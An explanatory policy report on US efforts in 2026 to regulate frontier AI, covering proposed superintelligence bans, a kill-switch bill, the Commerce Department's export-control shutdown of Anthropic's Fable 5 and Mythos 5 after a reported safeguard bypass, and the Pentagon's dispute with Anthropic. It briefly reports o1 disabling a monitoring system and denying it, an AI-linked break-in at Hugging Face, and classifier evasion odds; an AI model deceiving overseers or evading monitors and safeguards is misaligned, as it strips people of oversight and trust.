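The ban on superintelligence is harder to apply. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar dated September 3, applies the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human abilities across most fields.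 If Brockman was right, the ban could have made Astra illegal, because it includes systems that match human performance without exceeding it.

By September 23, the sponsors' definition required a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to their release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This definition is narrower, but whether a system meets it still depends on which humans it is compared with. A current model may do better than the average adult at most written tasks but worse than the best specialist at many of them.

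The definition in a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a group that opposes building superintelligence, avoids much of this problem. It refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built such a system, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill includes systems that only match humans, but only if they can work autonomously for long periods and potentially modify themselves in ways that could escape human control.

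Under the second half of the Sanders-Casar definition, a court could hardly establish that a system was able to disempower humanity until it had come close to doing so. Stress Testing Reality's *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, written by a lawyer, objects to bans that define the forbidden system by the catastrophe it could cause, because such bans take effect only after the damage is done.

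The bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" partly solve this problem, because officials can test for them earlier. Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Some existing models may already have the first two. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give meaningful help with such weapons. In tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 sometimes disabled a monitoring system after testers gave it a strong goal, and usually denied having done so when they asked.

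Whether those models would be illegal depends on how much help or deception counts. Roll Call says the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, while Stan calls self-modification a warning sign for officials to watch for. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let a company repair a model and keep it. Casar said that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but to ensure that, Congress would need to set a numerical or at least detailed threshold for each characteristic, since almost any capable model can deceive someone in some test.

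Casar also said the bill would ban "AI building AI". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes the target as models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Under that description, the ban would not cover a developer whose engineers approve each change, even if an AI model wrote nearly all of it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill, would let developers release models without approval but require them to keep the ability to shut down the most powerful ones. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Scripps News. The reported Human Control Over AI Act appears from its title to have a similar aim.

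A shutdown requirement is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, since an inspector can ask the developer to demonstrate a shutdown. But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the staff on call in June let the evaluation continue. Like the shutdown rule in SB 1047, it does little about models whose weights have left the company.

A kill switch is most useful when someone outside the company can order its use. H.R. 9925's emergency order would provide that power, so the two bills would work better together.

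### Incumbents, delay and political control

Licensing can protect large companies from competition. A $50 million application would add 5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $100 million one. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made critics suspicious for this reason. A high compute threshold avoids much of this problem, because a company that can afford 10^26 operations can usually afford an application. The 10^25 threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill avoids less of it. The pause might also help the current leaders, who could apparently keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to train a better one.

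Delay is a more serious drawback. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A frontier model would be obsolete after a wait that long. Delay would also harm patients who could have benefited from a medical discovery, or companies that needed a flaw in their software repaired.

More staff can shorten reviews. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and typical approval times fell from about two years to about one. An AI agency could also approve small changes to a licensed model quickly. But if Congress made approval automatic after a deadline, as it did for drugs in 1938, a reviewer with doubts would again have to look for gaps in the application.

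Political control is harder to fix. An opinion column, Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, accepts that advanced AI may be dangerous but warns that such a powerful cabinet department could become politicised, and questions whether the federal government is competent to run it. Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to a court would reduce the risk of politicisation. Congress could also give the job to a commission with members from both parties, as it did for nuclear power. A president would find a commission harder to control than a department under a single secretary, though Trump dismissed one of the nuclear commissioners in 2025.

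These objections helped make the bill's prospects poor even before the election. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass Congress, although some current employees of AI companies had endorsed it. Forkast called it a "legislative marker". The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Pressure for a ban grew again in November after Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said Congress could not wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

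### Foreign and open models

An American licence does not bind a developer in China unless it does business in the United States. If American developers led by nine months and stopped for 30 months while a Chinese competitor continued at its present pace, they would end the pause 21 months behind. The gap would be smaller if the competitor had been learning from American models, but American developers would probably still lose the lead after a long pause. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

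Sanders proposes an agreement with China, like the nuclear treaties Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union. His bill would direct the government to seek one and to use export controls against foreign AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed plan, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe AI applications.

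Supporters also argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing. This is a good argument for a treaty but a weaker one for the United States stopping alone, because a foreign government that doubts the danger would carry on. Roll Call reports that people in the industry object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. His reply explains why he wants binding rules but does not address what China would do.

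Licensing makes more sense for open models that American companies release, because withdrawing a licence later would not recall copies people had already downloaded. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill defines deployment to include open releases. Neither bill could stop an American from downloading a comparable model that a foreign company had already posted, unless Congress also restricted the use of such models.

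### Licensing development as well as release

A licence for release would not have applied to the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposed ban on deployment has the same gap because it applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Their proposal would require developers to take part in testing and supply information earlier, once they take steps to begin a training run. The Energy Department could therefore have requested the research model, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing it.

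The Sanders-Casar bill requires a plan before development and monitoring at every stage. Nuclear law has long worked in a similar way, requiring one permit to build a reactor and another to run it under the traditional procedure. Drug companies also need permission to begin human trials, although they can start 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects.

An applicant can prove even less about a model before training than after it, because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. But the applicant can show how it will contain the model. An inspector can try to reach the internet from inside a test environment, check who receives the alerts, and ask whether those people have the authority to stop a test. OpenAI would probably have failed this inspection in the summer of 2026. Regulators could judge an application for this kind of licence much more easily than one that required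 proof that the model was safe.

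## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export law to impose something close to a licence requirement on them. Congress has never required a licence to release an AI model. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer worldwide, and Fable 5, the version for the general public, was unavailable for almost 19 days.

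### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to chosen partners for defensive work. In early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through this programme, Project Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

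Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was taking both models offline for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed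 available.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration that Sunday to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on Monday. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

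### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes lists of items that need an export licence, which is the government's permission to send an item to a particular country or recipient. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

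The rules also cover sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States, because they can take what they learn home. Lawyers call such sharing a "deemed export". Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose, so under Lutnick's letter a Chinese citizen with permanent residence could use Fable 5 in San Francisco, but a Canadian on a work visa could not.

The only sure way for Anthropic to comply was to shut the models down, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute points out that people could register without giving a nationality and could easily disguise their location with commercial software. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

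The order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. If the company had checked passports, an American criminal could have kept exploiting the bypass while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access to the model. An American with lawful access could also have forwarded the model's answers abroad, as R Street notes. The same order would therefore protect the public less if developers could verify users' nationality.

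### What the bypass exposed

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter or any evidence for it. Bloomberg published a copy of the letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not explain how these would help them or what officials had found. The public can check which laws he relied on but not whether the facts supported the order.

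David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

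Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing special. On June 12 it described the results as a few minor software flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on June 30 that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also said nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking skills, although testers had spent thousands of hours looking before the release.

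If those results are right, the shutdown did little to keep these abilities from a foreign military, which could have used Kimi instead. But a skilled attacker might have developed the method further and obtained more than Amazon's researchers did. Officials had some reason to worry about that, because Anthropic itself said the underlying model was better at hacking than any other.

Almost all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. But Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one security researcher who saw Amazon's work also disputed that it was a bypass and called it defensive research. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials acted partly because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company. On the published evidence,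 Anthropic has the better case about this bypass, but the government may have had reasons it did not disclose.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8.

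A rate of 99% would be weak protection if one success were enough. If an attacker tried 100 times and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be

1 - 0.99^100 = about 0.63, or 63%.

Anthropic replies that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it has other safeguards, including monitoring for misuse. Repeated attempts would give that monitoring more to detect. The new classifier also inconveniences ordinary customers by blocking more of their harmless requests during routine programming.

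CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to stay offline for so long. But Anthropic relayed the assessment to the public, and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order.

Anthropic also made promises about future models:

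- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- The company will quickly notify officials of significant bypasses and let them test the repairs.
- It will give the government staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for the industry.

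Anthropic is also drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. Such a scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, though developers may be lenient when they design one for themselves.

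Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. About a week later, a White House official denied that OpenAI needed such permission to release GPT-5.6.

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The second power is a poor fit because the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies.

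The harder problem is what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possibilities.

1. The model weights. These fit export law best, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
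2. Dangerous answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's order restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.
3. Any use of the model. This is what the order covered, and it has the weakest legal support.

BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access but has not become law. The bill suggests that lawmakers thought BIS did not already have that power.

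The government's best reply is that remote use can give away part of a model. A foreign company can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original source code from it. The essay reasons that answering a question should likewise not count as a deemed export just because distillation is possible.

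Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the case for a fast, broad suspension persuasive if officials believed that the bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities. On this view, they were right to stop the possible export before settling the technical argument. Such a risk is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not make remote use an export.

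A court might accept the government's judgment about the danger, since judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. They are less likely to accept its reading of the statute, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency. A court would probably uphold an order limited to the weights but strike down a worldwide ban on foreigners using a hosted model.

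No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. Because no court has rejected its legal theory, Commerce could use that theory again, and other short orders may also end before a judge can rule.

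### Notice, proof, appeal and equal treatment

The letter was very effective at stopping a closed model. It took a widely used product off the market within hours, whereas officials using H.R. 9925's emergency order would normally have to hear from the developer first. But such a letter would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, though it could have barred their foreign colleagues from using the models.

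Anthropic got little formal notice of the order. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks said that Anthropic then refused a request to fix or withdraw the model, while Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. If Sacks is right, the company had a warning, but the order came at most three days after the release.

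Lutnick set no standard of proof that others could apply. Anthropic says that no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier model could stay on sale. Officials may have had a higher, unpublished standard in mind. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the statute requires for new controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

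Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the application would go to the department that had imposed the requirement. Going to court would also have been difficult, because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion did, but showing that the evidence for an order is weak may not be enough to overturn it. The order also had no end date, whereas a provisional order under H.R. 9925 would lapse after 45 days at most.

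The order looks worst in how it treats Anthropic compared with its competitors. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, competitors' models could do everything described in Amazon's report, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, cited the June order as proof that it had been right to break with the company. Rozenshtein notes that the order could look to Anthropic like part of a vindictive campaign.

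There is also evidence that the order was not retaliation. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. OpenAI also came under pressure and limited its release of GPT-5.6, though it received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's. A published standard, applied to all leading models, would have made it much easier to tell a security decision from a political one.

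The shutdown also harmed security, because organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost it for two weeks. The case may also discourage companies from letting partners test their safeguards, since a partner's report led to the shutdown.

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

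### The rule of November 2026

In November, BIS extended its control over remote access to cover chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop foreign companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

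The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For an H100 chip, that measure is its 989 trillion operations a second, counted in trillions, multiplied by the 16 bits in each number:

989 x 16 = 15,824 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,824 = about 758 chips.

At the speed in the earlier training example, 758 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch.

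Companies can read this rule, calculate whether it covers them and comment on it, none of which Anthropic could do in June. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies on a significant scale have 90 days to get a licence. But the rule has a similar legal weakness. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, and that it is unclear whether the agency has authority for every part of the new rule.

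*Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that the rule also removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control on models that exceed stated technical limits, using a category meant for new technologies. Otherwise, officials who want to restrict a model quickly would probably have to send another letter, which H.R. 9925 would still allow.

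## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to restrict Fable 5. When the government is the customer, it doesn't need such a law, because it can refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts its terms. It can also require security checks before a product handles sensitive data, and exclude a supplier from the government's own work and sometimes from its contractors' work.

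In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used this power to try to remove two of Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models.

### The contracts of 2025

In June 2025, the Defense Department gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototype AI tools for combat and office work. In July, it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling, bringing the total for the four companies to as much as $800 million. It mainly wanted agents that could carry out multistep tasks across a range of national security missions. The ceilings overstate the money involved, since the department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing.

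According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers.

The terms for Claude Gov allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see the Pentagon's requests or alter a model once the Pentagon had it.

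### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

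The clause matters because the law places few limits on either use. For example, agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts can follow only a few people through such data, but an AI model might profile millions. No statute bans autonomous weapons. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it.

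Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible. He also said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

The department worried that Anthropic might interfere in operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

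On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because he would be treating Claude as too dangerous to buy in one case and too important to do without in the other. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

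### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. About an hour after the post, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

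Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have made Amazon choose between its defence contracts and its investment in Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

The formal designation of March 3 was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from defence work, and the department's chief information officer then ordered its products removed from department systems within 180 days. A manufacturer that uses Claude to write software for both a missile and an airliner would have to stop using it on the missile but could continue on the airliner, whereas the post would have barred both. Contractors also have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

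The government's power over Anthropic came mainly from what it could make other companies do. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most it could earn in a year from its two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon.

### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10, after senators warned in 2010 that the globalisation of the technology industry had exposed military systems to attack. The department's instructions at the time described a threat from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which Congress passed amid concern about products such as antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

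Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
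| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld, September 25 |

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of defence contracts but could work for other agencies.

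Lin issued her final ruling on August 27, making her order against the government permanent. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fit section 3252's definition and that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings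 for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Why the judges disagreed

The two rulings can both be correct readings of the statutes, since only section 3252 requires an "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He accepted that the company did so with "noble intentions" but held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

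Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Henderson's reading seems better because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's reading also has no obvious limit, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

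The courts also viewed the facts differently. The majority pointed out that Claude had refused government researchers' questions and that the department feared a defence system might "fail to engage". But Lin noted that the researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. By the time she ruled, the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. It still argued that the company might secretly alter a future model, though the department tests each new model before using it.

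It is hard to establish why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit's majority attributed the action to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, while Lin attributed it to Anthropic's public criticism. The refusal and the criticism happened together, but the evidence better supports Lin's explanation. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The department is unlikely to have kept negotiating if it really expected sabotage.

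### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but never did, so no court has ruled on the threat. The government pays for what it receives under the act, but a company that wilfully refuses a priority defence order commits a crime. Trump used the act in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators.

Its power over a developer would depend on what the government ordered:

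- **An existing model.** The government would have a good case for requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude Gov, or to serve the military before other customers if computing power ran short.
- **The same model without limits on its use.** This is much less certain. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its two prohibitions were such terms. The government could reply that it had negotiated special terms before, and that the act's broader power to allocate services overrides them.
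- **A retrained model.** The government's case would be weakest here, because a supplier may also reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could add that forcing it to change what its model says would violate the First Amendment, though that argument is largely untested.

Hegseth might have needed only the second kind of order, since Lin found that Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. But if Claude's training made it refuse the work, he would have needed the third kind. One of Amodei's main concerns was that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets, and no order could have changed that.

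### Who should decide on lawful military uses

The department's best argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not Anthropic's chief executive. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a supplier will not object halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

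The department also said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who could rule out these uses.

Anthropic's supporters reply that sellers set terms all the time and that the department could buy from someone else. Amodei had offered to help it switch. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its suppliers but not to punish one for criticising it.

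The department can fairly answer that cancelling its own contract would have left Claude in its contractors' products. That justifies telling contractors not to use Claude in defence work, but not barring them from all business with Anthropic or calling the company a security threat without first hearing its side. Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already include ways to deal with a risky subcontractor.

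The democratic argument would also be stronger if Congress had authorised the disputed uses. Hegseth, an appointee, set the "any lawful use" policy by memo. Congress could decide when the military may use AI for domestic surveillance or lethal force, rather than leaving the decision to the department or its suppliers.

### How OpenAI and others settled the question

OpenAI reached a deal for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus one against using AI alone for high-stakes decisions about people. But its contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and limited autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentionally using the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

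OpenAI also kept control of its safety systems, ran its models only in the cloud and had its own security-cleared staff involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the reported safety arrangements "safety theater".

xAI accepted the department's "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February. Google reportedly did much the same in April, with wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but no right to veto lawful operations.

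OpenAI's contract thus gives less protection than Anthropic's terms if the department changes its policy on autonomous weapons. But in practice, a company that runs its own safety systems may be better able to stop a prohibited use than Anthropic, which could not see how the department used Claude. This also makes the designation harder to defend as a security measure, because if the danger is a supplier that can interfere with a model, OpenAI's arrangement seems to pose at least as much of it, and the department accepted OpenAI's terms.

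### When the government needs the product

Federal agencies remained willing to use Anthropic's models despite the company's supposed threat to national security. The Pentagon gave itself months to stop using Claude. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos, while the White House discussed working with the company. In October, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as evidence of what the government could lose by excluding Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

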